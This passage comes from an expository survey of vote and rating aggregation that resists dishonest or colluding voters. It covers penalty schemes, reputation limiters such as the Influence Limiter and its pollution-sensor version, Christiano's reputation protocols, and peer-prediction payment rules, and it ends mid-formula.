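The Most Probable Realisation rule finds this solution without a table. For each answer, the organiser finds the most probable group of honest voters who could all have given it, then declares the answer whose group has the highest probability. When Dee votes yes and the others vote no, the most probable group has probability 15.2% for yes and 1.8% for no, so the organiser declares yes.

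Wang and colleagues prove that no rule has higher robustness than this one if voters are honest independently, each with a probability above one half. They also prove that the rule always gives the same result as log-odds weighting, with the probability of honesty in place of reliability. Dee's weight is 2.94 and the others have 0.41 each. With reliabilities, the formula gives the accuracy that the organiser should expect, but with probabilities of honesty it gives a minimum, because liars who sometimes vote truthfully can only raise the actual accuracy.

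The two rules can give different results when a voter is more likely to be dishonest than honest. Suppose three voters have honesty probabilities of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.42. The first votes B and the second votes A. Log-odds weighting gives the third voter a negative weight, so the least trusted voter decides the result, and whichever option they vote for loses. Under the Most Probable Realisation rule, the organiser ignores this voter and declares B either way.

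The proofs assume that honest voters always report the correct answer, which Wang and colleagues call the strong assumption of honesty. They think this is reasonable when honest people see the same evidence, as when judging whether an app is malware, but unreasonable for questions like investment advice. An organiser can allow for honest mistakes by counting them as dishonesty. If Dee is honest 95% of the time and right 90% of the time when honest, the organiser enters 0.855 for her, and the guarantee drops to 85.5%. This is safe as long as the mistakes are independent, but it treats every mistake as part of a coordinated attack.

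The organiser also needs to know how likely each voter is to be honest, which Wang and colleagues take as given. The organiser can't work this out from voting records, because a patient liar can build up an excellent record before lying.

### When one liar makes others more likely

Dishonest voters often come in groups. If one account turns out to be fake, the organiser has more reason to suspect that others belong to the same person. One voter's honesty is therefore not independent of another's, and the organiser needs a probability for each possible set of honest voters.

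The Most Probable Realisation rule can perform badly here. Suppose there are four possibilities:

- only the first voter is honest (30%)
- only the third voter is honest (25%)
- the second and third voters are honest (25%)
- all three are honest (20%)

The most probable single explanation always favours the first voter, so the rule follows that voter and guarantees a correct result 50% of the time. Following the third voter would guarantee 70%. The rule does worse because it compares explanations one at a time, without accounting for the third voter being honest in most of them.

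Finding the best rule for such cases is hard in general. We can draw a dot for each possible group of honest voters and a line between any two groups that share a member. The organiser wants the set of dots with the greatest total probability in which every two dots are connected. Such a set is called a clique, and finding large cliques is a standard hard problem in computer science.

Wang and colleagues prove that the organiser's problem is at least as hard as finding the largest clique in a network, meaning the largest set of dots that are all connected to each other. They turn any network into a voting problem by making each line a voter and each dot the group of voters whose lines touch it. Two groups then share a voter exactly when a line connects their dots, so a fast method for finding the best voting rule would also find the largest clique. The organiser's problem is therefore NP-hard,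 and nobody knows a method that solves every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input size).

Approximate methods do well when there are few voters. In simulations with three to eleven voters, a local search that repeatedly swapped groups in and out of the safe family generally gave the best guarantees, and majority voting was clearly worse than the alternatives. Getting a probability for every possible group of voters is probably a bigger obstacle than the computation. Thirty voters form more than a billion groups, and Wang and colleagues leave open where the organiser would get these probabilities.

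Choosing at random sometimes beats every fixed rule. In one of the paper's examples, with eleven voters, there is a 67% chance that at least ten are honest and a 33% chance that only four are. The best fixed rule is right at least 79% of the time. If the organiser picks at random among the answers with at least four votes, the guarantee rises to 83.5%. At most two answers can have that many votes, so even when only four voters are honest, the organiser picks their answer at least half the time.

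### Penalties for disagreement

Jagabathula and colleagues assume that most voters are honest and look for those whose voting patterns don't fit, without requiring a probability of honesty for each voter. The organiser can then discard the suspicious voters and apply any of the usual methods to the remaining votes.

The simpler version uses soft penalties. On each question where people disagree, each voter gets a penalty of 1 divided by the number of votes for their answer. If seven people vote yes and three vote no, each yes voter gets 0.14 and each no voter gets 0.33. A voter's score is their average penalty over all disputed questions, and the organiser removes the voters with the highest scores.

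This works against people who answer "yes" to everything, whether from laziness or because they know most answers are "yes". Removing everyone who only says "yes" can be disastrous, since some honest voters may have seen only questions where "yes" was correct. Soft penalties avoid this, because an honest voter who agrees with everyone else gets little or no penalty.

Jagabathula and colleagues prove that always-yes voters have higher expected penalties than honest ones under two conditions. The share of honest voters times their average reliability must be above one half, so if honest voters are right 80% of the time, they must make up more than 62.5% of the crowd. The correct answer must also not be "yes" too often. With ten votes per question, 80% honest voters and an average honest reliability of 0.9, the limit under their formula is about 75% of questions. Above that, always-yes voters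 are right so often that the penalties no longer distinguish them from honest voters.

A small coalition can defeat soft penalties. Suppose 1,000 honest voters, who are always right, each answer five of 1,000 questions, and each question gets five honest votes. Six colluders answer all 1,000 questions wrongly. They are 0.6% of the crowd, but they win every question by six votes to five. Honest voters get a penalty of 0.20 each and colluders 0.17, so the organiser removes honest voters. EM also gets every question wrong if it starts from the majority answers.

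Hard penalties are designed for this attack. On each disputed question, the organiser picks one person from the yes side and one from the no side, and each takes a full penalty of 1. The organiser makes these choices for all questions together, spreading the penalties as evenly as possible. This assignment, called an optimal semi-matching, minimises the sum of d(d + 1)/2 over all voters, where d is the number of penalties a voter receives. Each extra penalty on the same voter adds more to the sum than the one before.

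In the example, the thousand honest voters get one penalty each, while the six colluders must share another thousand, about 167 each. If the organiser then settles each question in favour of the side whose chosen representative has fewer penalties, all 1,000 answers are right.

Cleverer colluders would vote less often. Suppose fifty of them attack ten questions that at most fifty honest voters answered. A different colluder copies each of these voters, but votes the opposite way on the ten questions. If the correct answers to the ten were reversed, honest voters and colluders would swap places and the ballots would look the same. Any rule that uses only the ballots must therefore get at least five of the ten wrong in one of these two cases.

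By this argument, if each question has r honest votes, k colluders can spoil at least about k/(2r) questions under any such rule. Jagabathula and colleagues also prove an upper limit for their own rule. When honest voters are always right, the number of spoiled questions is at most the sum of the 2k largest hard penalties among honest voters. In the example, six colluders can spoil at most 12 questions and fifty can spoil at most 100, however they vote. Under majority voting, either group could spoil all 1,000.

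The upper limit gets looser when some honest voters make mistakes, because they count towards the possible damage much like extra colluders. The proof doesn't cover the usual model, in which every honest voter has some chance of error.

Jagabathula and colleagues tested the method on five sets of labels from real crowds. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers before and after removing up to ten workers with the highest hard penalties.

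| Task | Simple majority | EM | Karger and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | 8.1 → 7.5 | 7.0 → 6.7 | 50.3 → 8.4 |
| Order of events | 6.1 → 5.6 | 5.9 → 5.9 | 43.1 → 6.3 |
| Relevance of documents, smaller set | 25.7 → 19.5 | 29.8 → 18.8 | 25.5 → 24.9 |
| Relevance of documents, larger set | 35.8 → 32.2 | 33.0 → 31.4 | 42.6 → 34.4 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 30.4 → 26.7 | 28.8 → 28.3 | 34.2 → 29.5 |

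The gains are very large for the method that did so poorly in the earlier comparison, and mostly modest for the other two. They are also somewhat overstated, because each table entry uses whichever number of removed workers, from one to ten, worked best. An organiser who doesn't already know the answers can't make that choice. Across all ten choices, hard penalties lowered the original accuracy about 30% of the time and matched or improved it the rest of the time.

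Most of the removed workers gave nearly everything the same label or gave labels unrelated to the truth. Some were accurate on one kind of answer and poor on the other, perhaps because their idea of a positive tweet was unusual. This shows that the method can detect careless and biased workers, but the evidence that it resists organised liars comes from the proofs.

### Recovering good items when most raters are unreliable

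All of this fails if liars outnumber honest voters and can imitate them. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that a crowd's ratings can still be useful in that case if the organiser judges some items personally.

In this setting, a crowd rates a large collection of items, as when students grade one another's essays. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, and the rest may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The organiser wants to find the best fraction β of the items and accepts a list whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most ε below that of the ideal list.

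Reliable raters can make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are independent. They can also be harsher or more lenient than the organiser, but must rank the items in roughly the same order. The organiser decides at random who rates what, so the members of a coalition can't all choose the same item.

The method looks for a large group of raters with the same taste. The raters' favourites can be written as a grid with a row for each rater and a column for each item, with a 1 where the item is one of the rater's favourites and a 0 elsewhere. The reliable raters have roughly the same favourites, so their rows are nearly identical. If they were exactly identical, that part of the grid would have rank 1, meaning every row in it is a multiple of a single row.

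Most of the grid is empty because each person rates only a few items. Two reliable raters will probably have no items in common, so the organiser can't compare them directly. But each of them overlaps with other raters, who overlap with others again, and a pattern shared by a quarter of the crowd leaves traces throughout the grid. The organiser uses these traces to fill in the gaps:

1. Choose a set of favourites for every rater that fits their actual ratings as well as possible, while keeping the grid's nuclear norm below a limit. The nuclear norm is the sum of the grid's singular values, and limiting it favours grids whose rows follow a few common patterns.
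2. Rate some randomly chosen items personally, after everyone else has finished.
3. Score each row by how highly the organiser rated its favourites, and average the best-scoring fraction α of the rows.
4. Turn this average into a definite list of items by a random rounding procedure.

Every row must contain the same number of favourites. Otherwise a spammer could give half the items top marks and have more influence than an honest rater who praised only the best tenth. The limit on the nuclear norm is the only constraint that connects different raters' rows, so liars can affect the reliable rows only through it. Most of the proof shows that this effect is small.

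The organiser's own ratings are essential once reliable raters are no longer a majority. Suppose only a quarter of the crowd is reliable. The other three quarters can form three groups that each imitate the reliable raters, but with the items shuffled in a different way. The organiser then sees four equally large and equally consistent groups, each with a different list of favourites, and the crowd's ratings don't show which group is reliable. This is the same problem as Dee against Eli and Fay, since the groups have no member in common.

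But if reliable raters are a fraction α of the crowd, at most 1/α separate groups can be that large, and the organiser can tell which of them has good taste by making a few judgments personally. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) generalises this approach. The organiser first uses the untrusted data to produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate, and then chooses between them with verified data. The amount of verified data needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling the candidates adds only a little work.

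### What the guarantee costs

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that their method succeeds with probability 99% if the number of ratings per rater is of order

1/(βα³ε⁴),

and the number of ratings by the organiser is about

1/(βε²),

up to a logarithmic factor. Neither grows with the size of the collection if there are as many raters as items. An organiser with a million essays has no more to read than one with a hundred thousand.

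Halving α, the share of reliable raters, multiplies each rater's work by eight but barely changes the organiser's. Halving ε, the tolerated loss of quality, multiplies each rater's work by sixteen and the organiser's by a little over four.

An obvious objection is that these methods need too many ratings to be practical. Suppose a quarter of the raters are reliable and the organiser wants the best tenth of the items with a quality loss of at most 0.1. The formulas then require about 1,000 ratings from the organiser and 6.4 million from each rater. They leave out constant factors, so these aren't real estimates, but nobody will rate millions of items. The other results in this section assume worse behaviour than is usual in practice, since most wrong answers in ordinary labelling work come from bored people. Wang and colleagues' guarantees assume that every dishonest voter always does the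 most damaging thing possible, and Jagabathula and colleagues' bounds assume colluders who can see all the honest votes.

Part of the reply is that the formulas may overstate the work. The organiser's share is close to the minimum for any method, at least when α is no larger than β, but Steinhardt and colleagues admit that the raters' share is probably higher than it needs to be. They suggest, without proof, that it could perhaps be reduced to something like log(1/α) divided by the product of ε² and the smaller of α and β. In the example, that would be about 1,400 ratings per person instead of 6.4 million.

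*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows that each person can do much less work if there are enough people. Suppose everyone rates two random items as good or bad, and reliable raters make no mistakes. For any two items, there are four possible pairs of ratings. If more than a quarter of the raters are reliable, the correct pair must appear more than a quarter of the time. At least one of the other three must then appear less than a quarter of the time, so the organiser can rule it out. Doing this for every two items leaves so few possibilities that the organiser needs only a fixed number of verified answers to get nearly all the items right, however many items there are.

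If each person rates r items, the share of reliable raters only has to exceed 1/2^r. With ten ratings each, that is one person in 1,024, or about one in 357 if reliable raters are wrong 10% of the time. No method can work with a smaller share, because at the threshold the liars can make every combination of ratings equally common, and the data then contain no information. However, the crowd must have more than n^r people for n items. For a thousand items, that means over a million people if each rates two items, or an impossible 10^30 if each rates ten.

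An organiser can also use fewer verified answers by requesting them only when the crowd is split. In *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021), the organiser accepts the crowd's answer when nearly everyone agrees. Otherwise, the organiser gets a verified answer and keeps only the workers who gave that answer. A split means that many workers were wrong, so each verified answer also removes many bad workers.

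Accuracy is harder to improve. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods for estimating averages produced lists in which even the best candidate could be quite far from the true average. Verified data can identify the best candidate on such a list but can't make it more accurate.

A worst-case guarantee is most useful when someone is likely to look for the worst case. An organiser buying image labels at a few cents each does better with EM and perhaps a filter for careless workers. But if a vote decides whether a million people install an app, an attacker may well study the rule. Even then, the organiser has to know roughly what fraction of voters are honest, because all three guarantees depend on it. Someone who can easily open new accounts can make that fraction almost as small as they like.

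## Third view: limit how much harm each voter can do

An organiser can protect a vote by limiting how much harm each voter can do, without knowing who the liars are or how many there are. New voters start with almost no influence. They gain influence when their votes move the result towards the truth and lose it when their votes move the result away. If the organiser tracks these gains and losses correctly, a liar can never do much more harm than the good they have already done.

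Unlike truth discovery, this approach needs the organiser to learn the correct answers eventually. But it works even if most voters lie, however well informed or coordinated they are.

### The weighted majority algorithm

Part of the idea comes from research on learning from expert advice. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) studies a forecaster who hears yes/no predictions from n experts, makes a prediction, and then learns the correct answer. In the simplest version, every expert starts with a weight of 1. The forecaster picks the answer with more total weight behind it, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

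If the best expert has made m mistakes so far, the forecaster has made at most

2.41 × (m + log₂ n).

Blum gives a short proof in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*. Whenever the forecaster is wrong, at least half the total weight was on the wrong answer. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M mistakes the total is at most n × (3/4)^M. The total is also at least (1/2)^m, the weight of the best expert after m mistakes. Combining these two limits and solving for M gives the bound.

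Suppose there are 1,000 voters and the best of them makes ten mistakes. The weighted majority then makes at most 48, whatever the other 999 do. With a million voters and only one that good, the limit rises to just 72. Littlestone and Warmuth also show that the limit falls back to 48 if 1,000 of the million make at most ten mistakes each.

The factor of 2.41 is a problem when even the best voter is often wrong. The forecaster can reduce it by following one voter, picked at random with probability proportional to weight. If the forecaster also multiplies the weights of mistaken voters by 3/4 instead of 1/2, the expected number of mistakes is below 1.15m + 4 ln n.

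These bounds compare the forecaster with the best voter, and they allow a liar to do a lot of damage. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) examines a pool with one honest voter, who is right with a fixed probability, and one malicious voter, who knows every correct answer. Suppose the honest voter is right 90% of the time and wins ties. The liar votes correctly until the honest voter makes a mistake, which leaves the liar with twice the honest voter's weight. The liar then decides the next result and votes for the wrong answer. If the honest voter gets that question right, their weights are equal again, and the liar waits for the next mistake.

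In the long run, the result is wrong 19% of the time, compared with 10% for the honest voter alone. That is 90 extra mistakes in 1,000 questions and 900 in 10,000, and the total grows without limit as more questions are asked. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (2020) concludes that the classical algorithm cannot resist a malicious expert. The paper also proves that an adaptive version, which resists better, is close to the best a forecaster can do when there are many rounds.

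### The Influence Limiter

Resnick and Sami wanted a limit on harm that stays the same however many questions there are. They put this ahead of accuracy because an attacker who can do little damage has little reason to attack. Their method, the Influence Limiter, adjusts voters' weights with experience and borrows an idea from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A trader's profit in these markets depends on the price at the time of the trade, so traders make money by moving the price towards the eventual outcome.

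They designed it for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict whether a particular person will like something. The correct answer is that person's own rating, which arrives later. For a vote on a question of fact, a verified answer would take its place. The organiser handles ratings one at a time:

1. Work out what the prediction would be if the new rating counted in full.
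2. Move the published prediction part of the way there. The fraction is the rater's weight, which is their reputation or 1, whichever is smaller.
3. When the correct answer arrives, score the rating by how much it would have reduced the squared error if it had counted in full. Scores run from −1 to 1.
4. Add the weight times the score to the rater's reputation.

Suppose the published probability that an app is malware is 60%, and a new rater with reputation 0.01 would push it down to 20%. The organiser moves the probability one hundredth of the way, to 59.6%. The app turns out to be malware. Counting the rating in full would have raised the squared error from 0.16 to 0.64, so the rating's score is −0.48, and the rater's reputation falls to about 0.005. The rating actually raised the squared error by about 0.003.

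A reputation can never fall below zero, because the lowest score is −1 and the weight is never larger than the reputation. A rater's total deductions therefore can't exceed their starting reputation plus everything they have earned. Each deduction is also at least as large as the harm the rater caused, because moving part of the way towards a bad prediction raises the squared error less than proportionally. So a rater's total harm minus their total help is at most their starting reputation.

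To limit the damage from n fake identities to c, the organiser gives everyone a starting reputation of c/n. With a starting reputation of 0.01, a hundred fake accounts can add at most 1 to the total squared error across all questions, which is the error from one completely wrong prediction. This limit is the same for a hundred questions or a million.

Unlike scoring by agreement, this method gives almost no reputation to a rater who repeats what earlier ratings have already established, even if they are right, because their rating barely changes the prediction. Reputation grows only when the prediction improves, so someone who wants more influence does best to rate honestly.

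### What honest raters lose

A very low limit on influence also leaves honest newcomers with almost no effect on the result. Suppose an honest rater starts with a reputation of 0.01 and every rating earns a score of 0.5. Each rating then multiplies the rater's reputation by 1.5 until it reaches 1.

| Rating | Weight | Improvement credited | Improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 0.005 | 0.495 |
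| 4th | 3% | 0.017 | 0.483 |
| 7th | 11% | 0.057 | 0.443 |
| 10th | 38% | 0.192 | 0.308 |
| 12th | 86% | 0.432 | 0.068 |
| 13th | 100% | 0.500 | 0 |

After twelve ratings, the rater has full influence. Those twelve could have improved the predictions by 6.0 in total, but the organiser lost 4.7 of that. The organiser loses nothing more after that, however many ratings the rater gives.

Because reputation grows exponentially, much stronger protection costs only a little more. With a starting reputation of 0.0001, a hundred times lower, the same rater needs 23 ratings instead of twelve and the loss is 10.4. Resnick and Sami prove the general version for raters whose ratings are informative but imperfect: the extra error from limiting an honest rater, added up over everything they rate, is at most of order log(n/c). (They later proved that any equally robust method must lose about as much in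 the worst case.)

A loss of this size is negligible for someone who rates hundreds of items but nearly total for someone who rates five, because their weight on the fifth rating is only 5%. The method would therefore be a poor choice for paid strangers who each label one batch and never return.

Suppose the rater in the table turns dishonest after twelve ratings, with a reputation of 1.30. If the next two ratings each score −1, the first lowers the reputation by 1.00 and the second removes the remaining 0.30. Since the earlier ratings improved the predictions by at least 1.29, the net damage is at most 0.01, as guaranteed. But the first lie counted in full and may have ruined the prediction for that item. Resnick and Sami accept this deliberately. A fixed cap on every rater's effect on each item would prevent it, but would also discard more of the information that good raters provide.

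### A version for pollution sensors

*Limiting the Influence of Low Quality Information in Community Sensing* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2016) adapts the method to air pollution maps. Private owners run cheap sensors across a city, and an organiser combines their readings into a map. Some owners have reasons to cheat. A factory owner, for instance, could install sensors that report clean air. The organiser also has a few accurate sensors, which report less often, and uses their readings as the correct answers.

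The original Influence Limiter needs far too much computation here. The organiser has a pollution model that turns any set of readings into a map, and wants to be able to use any such model without knowing how it works inside. The organiser therefore can't enter a tenth of a reading, but can give the first sensor a weight of one tenth by mixing the map that includes its reading with the map that doesn't.

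The second sensor needs two runs of the model because its reading has to count in full while the first still counts for only a tenth. The organiser therefore mixes a map made from both readings with a map made from the second alone. The third sensor needs four runs, one for each combination of the first two readings, and each further sensor needs twice as many as the one before. With forty sensors, a single round would take more than a trillion runs.

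Radanovic and Faltings avoid this by accepting each reading in full or not at all. If a sensor's reputation is ρ, the organiser accepts its reading with probability

ρ/(ρ + 1).

That is 9% for a reputation of 0.1, 50% for a reputation of 1 and 90% for a reputation of 9. Each reading now needs one run of the model, so forty sensors need forty runs. When an accurate sensor reports, the organiser scores every reading by how much it improved the map, or would have improved it, and multiplies the reputation of the sensor that sent it by 1 + score/2. The score can come from almost any measure of a map's quality, whereas the original method needs squared errors and yes/no outcomes. A yes/no question such as "is the level above 30?" would treat readings of 35 and 50 as equally good.

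This version, the Community Sensing Influence Limiter, also has a ceiling on harm. The expected effect of a reading is its score times the probability of acceptance. A little algebra shows that each update multiplies ρ + 1 by

1 + ½ × (expected effect).

The logarithm of ρ + 1 therefore rises by at most half the expected effect. This logarithm starts below ρ₀, the sensor's starting reputation, and never falls below zero, so one sensor's expected effects always add up to at least −2ρ₀. The original bound holds for every sequence of ratings, but this one holds only on average over the organiser's random choices, so an unlucky organiser can lose more.

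Radanovic and Faltings tested their method on four weeks of hourly nitrogen dioxide estimates for 116 places in Strasbourg, repeated twelve times to make 8,064 hours. Ten of the forty private sensors were honest and thirty were malicious. The malicious sensors followed one of four strategies, such as reporting accurately for the first 1,000 hours and then reporting low values. They compared their method with the Beta reputation system, a common method that accepts readings from every sensor whose reputation is above a fixed threshold, here 0.5.

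The Beta system worked against the strategy just described but failed against the other three, in which sensors behaved well whenever their reputation fell below 0.5. In two of those three cases, its average loss per hour was still growing at the end. The new method's average loss came close to zero against all four strategies. These results are convincing evidence against fixed thresholds, but they are a weak test of the new method, because three of the strategies exploited a threshold that it doesn't have. The theorem is better evidence that the new method would work against a cleverer attacker.

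Most of the guaranteed worst-case loss in this test comes from ignoring honest sensors. With a starting reputation of 0.1, the thirty malicious sensors can do at most 6 points of damage, while the estimated limit on the information lost from the ten honest ones is 104 points. A typical honest reading improved the map only slightly, so reputations grew by about 0.1% an hour. At that rate, a sensor needs about 2,300 hours, or more than three months, to reach a 50% chance of acceptance. That delay is acceptable for a sensor that runs for years, but few human voters would wait that long.

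### A guarantee for every honest group

Both versions need the organiser to score the same people repeatedly against a source everyone accepts. In a large online community, two people may deal with each other only once, and only they know how it went. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, sets out a protocol for this situation.

His main example is a community of people who can do each other favours. The giver of a favour loses 1, and the receiver gains slightly more than 1 on average but often gains nothing. A receiver who gained nothing can't tell whether it was bad luck or the giver only pretended to help. Other people can't tell whether the receiver is lying about having gained nothing.

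The protocol keeps a table with the probability that each pair of users should deal with each other. Every entry starts at 1, so newcomers begin with full trust, the opposite of how the Influence Limiter treats them. After each dealing, a learning algorithm uses the reported payoffs to choose, for each pair, a "join" adjustment that moves the probability towards 1 and a "cut" adjustment that moves it towards 0.

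Suppose some group of honest users, H, is doing much worse than it could. Then linking the members of H to one another and cutting their links to everyone else would bring a large improvement. The learning algorithm is guaranteed to do nearly as well as it would have done by making any fixed change of this kind repeatedly, so no group can keep missing a large improvement. This guarantee holds for every possible group at once, so the organiser never has to find out which one is honest.

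After T rounds among N users, with individual payoffs between −ρ and ρ, the expected total payoff of the members of H is at least

OPT(H) − O(ρ · (NT²)^(1/3)).

OPT(H) is what they would have earned if they had always dealt only with one another. The O notation leaves out a constant factor. The guarantee holds if users can pay each other, if only one side has anything at stake (as when someone chooses a film), or if both sides can expect to gain equally.

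Each dishonest user can cause the honest ones a loss proportional to k^(2/3), where k is the number of rounds per user. With eight times as many rounds, the possible loss is four times as large, so the loss per round is half as large. Because the total possible loss keeps growing with k, this guarantee is weaker than the Influence Limiter's, which puts a fixed limit on the loss. In exchange, it covers people who rarely hear from the same source twice and groups with incompatible tastes. For example, fans of horror films and fans of musicals each get the guarantee for their own group.

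*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) applies the same kind of guarantee to the weighted majority setting. Many users choose among the same M experts and report how well each expert did. If the organiser simply pooled the reports, a few liars could ruin the weights by praising bad experts. The algorithm therefore also learns which experts' advice to offer each user. When a user reports that an expert did badly, the algorithm offers that user less of the expert's advice, so honest users eventually stop receiving advice from experts whom only liars praise.

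Someone who learns alone loses about √(k log M) over k decisions, compared with following the best expert from the start. If a share α of the users is honest, and α is below one half, the loss per honest user in Christiano's method is about

√(k × (log M / |H| + log(1/α))),

where |H| is the number of honest users. With a million experts and 100 honest users among 1,000, that is √(2.4k) instead of √(13.8k), leaving out constant factors. The honest users do better by sharing their reports, even though nine out of ten users may be lying.

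Knowing who is friends with whom improves the bound further. *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (Christiano, 2017) replaces the share of users who are manipulative with the share of honest users' friendships that lead outside the honest group. If a quarter of all accounts are manipulative but only 1% of honest users' friendships are with them, the term containing this share shrinks from √(0.25k) to √(0.01k), a fifth of the size.

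The reputation protocol is far from practical, as Christiano admits. With plausible numbers, each user in the favours example would need tens of thousands of dealings before the guarantee became useful, though he expects that better bounds could reduce this to hundreds. The bounds are also too loose to discourage someone from opening many fake accounts. The protocol assumes that some users report honestly but gives them no reason to. A user can gain by slightly understating how well a dealing went, because the protocol charges people according to the benefits they report. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on bargaining, implies that no protocol can give the full guarantee and also make honest reporting everyone's best choice.

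### Where the correct answers come from

All these guarantees depend on feedback that liars can't control. The forecaster eventually learns the right answer, the recommender receives its user's opinion, and the pollution map has its accurate sensors. In Christiano's protocols, the feedback comes from the honest users, and the guarantee covers only them.

An organiser who used the declared result instead would lose the protection. The ceiling would still hold, but it would limit the distance from the declared result, and a strong enough coalition could make that result wrong every time.

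The organiser doesn't have to verify every answer. Suppose they check one question in ten, chosen at random after the ratings are in, and update reputations only on those. The ceiling on harm then applies to the checked questions. Because a liar can't tell which questions will be checked, the expected harm over all the questions is at most ten times that ceiling. Honest raters also need about ten times as many questions to gain full influence.

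Delay is more dangerous. If 1,000 questions are open at once, a new account with a weight of 0.01 can do up to 0.01 of damage on each before the first answer arrives, for a total of 10, which is a thousand times the intended limit. The organiser could prevent this by dividing each account's reputation among the open questions, but honest newcomers would then have even less influence. Christiano's protocol has the same weakness. It assumes that each dealing ends before the next begins, and if dealings overlap, its losses can grow in proportion to the number under way at once.

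### Immediate and delayed harm

The Influence Limiter and the sensor version count only how much a vote changes the prediction when it arrives. A vote can also do harm later by changing how the organiser interprets other people's votes.

Suppose a pollution model ignores a high reading as a probable fault if a nearby sensor has just reported clean air. The map already shows clean air, and a malicious sensor reports the same. If the organiser accepts this reading, the map doesn't change, so the reading scores zero. Then an honest sensor detects a cloud of pollution, but the model ignores its reading and the sensor earns no credit for the warning. The malicious reading caused this error without lowering its owner's reputation, so the owner can repeat the trick indefinitely.

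Resnick and Sami call this an important open problem. Traders in a prediction market can do something similar by misleading later traders and then profiting from their mistakes, though this is difficult. Resnick and Sami think the threat is worse in recommender systems because these usually combine ratings with a well-known formula, so an attacker can easily work out how a fake rating will affect later predictions.

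Radanovic and Faltings assume that malicious readings do little to spoil the information from honest ones. They argue that an attacker who relies on the order of the readings has to know when each round starts and ends, and that the organiser can hide this by waiting to tell owners when their reputations change. That would make the attack harder to time, but it wouldn't stop a sensor that reports clean air every hour, because some of those reports will arrive just before an honest warning.

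## Fourth view: reward voters so that honesty pays

The methods so far take voters' behaviour as given. But a lie is usually a choice, and many people who cast false votes have only a small reason to. They may want to finish sooner or avoid losing points for disagreeing with everyone else. If an honest vote earns more than a false one, these people have no reason to lie, and the organiser doesn't have to catch them.

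When answers can be verified, the organiser can simply pay for correct votes. In peer prediction, the organiser instead bases each voter's payment on a comparison with the ballot of another voter, called a peer. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, note that points can replace money if voters value every extra point equally. They also assume that voters care only about their payment, which excludes someone who praises a restaurant to bring it more business. A later section deals with voters who have outside reasons like this.

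Suppose throughout this section that a crowd answers a long list of yes/no questions, and "yes" is correct for half of them. Each voter who looks at a question gets a private impression of the answer, called a signal, which is right 80% of the time, independently of other voters' signals. Two honest voters agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so they agree 68% of the time.

Suppose the organiser gives voters one point for agreeing with a peer. A voter who expects the peer to be honest earns 0.68 points on average by voting honestly and 0.32 by voting against their signal. But if everyone votes "yes" on everything, each voter earns the full point every time without looking at the questions. No voter gains by being the first to stop, so this is an uninformative equilibrium, a stable pattern in which the votes carry no information about the questions.

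### Paying for a prediction

Paying for agreement also discourages unpopular answers, as with the disappointed buyer in the first section. If "yes" is correct for 90% of the questions, a voter whose signal is "no" still expects a peer to vote "yes" 62% of the time.

The peer-prediction method that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005 fixes this. The organiser treats each vote as a prediction of the peer's vote and pays for the prediction's accuracy, using a proper scoring rule. This is a formula under which forecasters expect the highest score when they give the probability they really believe. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, illustrate the method with the Brier rule. If q is the predicted probability that the peer votes "yes", the voter earns

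2q − q² − (1 − q)²

when the peer does vote "yes", and the same expression with 2(1 − q) in place of 2q when the peer votes "no".

In the lopsided example, a voter who sees "yes" should expect a peer to vote "yes" 78% of the time, and a voter who sees "no" should expect 62%. The organiser enters the matching number for each vote, which gives these payments:

| | Peer votes yes | Peer votes no |
|---|---|---|
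| Voter votes yes | 0.91 | −0.23 |
| Voter votes no | 0.70 | 0.24 |

A "no" vote earns 0.70 even when the peer votes "yes", because the organiser treats it as a 62% forecast of "yes". The voter who sees "no" now expects 0.53 from voting honestly and 0.47 from voting "yes". She doesn't need to calculate any of this if she trusts the organiser to do it properly. Miller and colleagues use a logarithmic scoring rule for the disappointed buyer and calculate that she loses an average of 0.69 points if she reports her bad experience and 0.75 if she hides it.

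The method needs different signals to lead to different beliefs about the peer. This condition, called stochastic relevance, fails only by coincidence. The method also needs the organiser and all the voters to share the same beliefs about how often each answer is correct and how accurate signals are, which is much harder to achieve. Suppose the organiser wrongly thinks that "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, and so predicts a 68% chance that the peer votes "yes" if the voter votes "yes", and a 32% chance if she votes "no". Under the Brier rule, she does best by casting the vote whose prediction is closest to her own belief. If she knows that "yes" is correct 90% of the time and she sees "no", she believes the peer has a 62% chance of voting "yes". This is closer to 68% than to 32%, so she votes "yes" even though she saw "no".

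Blind agreement also remains profitable. In the lopsided example, honest voters earn 0.63 on average, but they would earn 0.91 if they all voted "yes" every time. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that this flaw is unavoidable when two voters answer one yes/no question and report only their votes. To reward honesty, a scheme must pay more for matching a peer's "yes" than for failing to match it, and likewise for "no". The largest payment therefore goes to a match on one of the two answers, and voters receive it every time if they all give that answer.

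With more voters, honesty can be made to pay more than any other equilibrium. Kong and colleagues do this by comparing each vote with everyone else's and choosing the scoring rule carefully. Their method requires one answer to be more common than the other. If both are equally common, no payment rule can favour an honest crowd over one that reverses every vote, because of the same mirror-image problem that truth discovery has.

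### Asking voters what others will say

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) works without the organiser knowing any of the probabilities. Each voter gives an answer and also forecasts what share of the crowd will give each answer. A proper scoring rule determines the payment for the forecast. The payment for the answer is

log(actual share of the answer / average forecast of that share),

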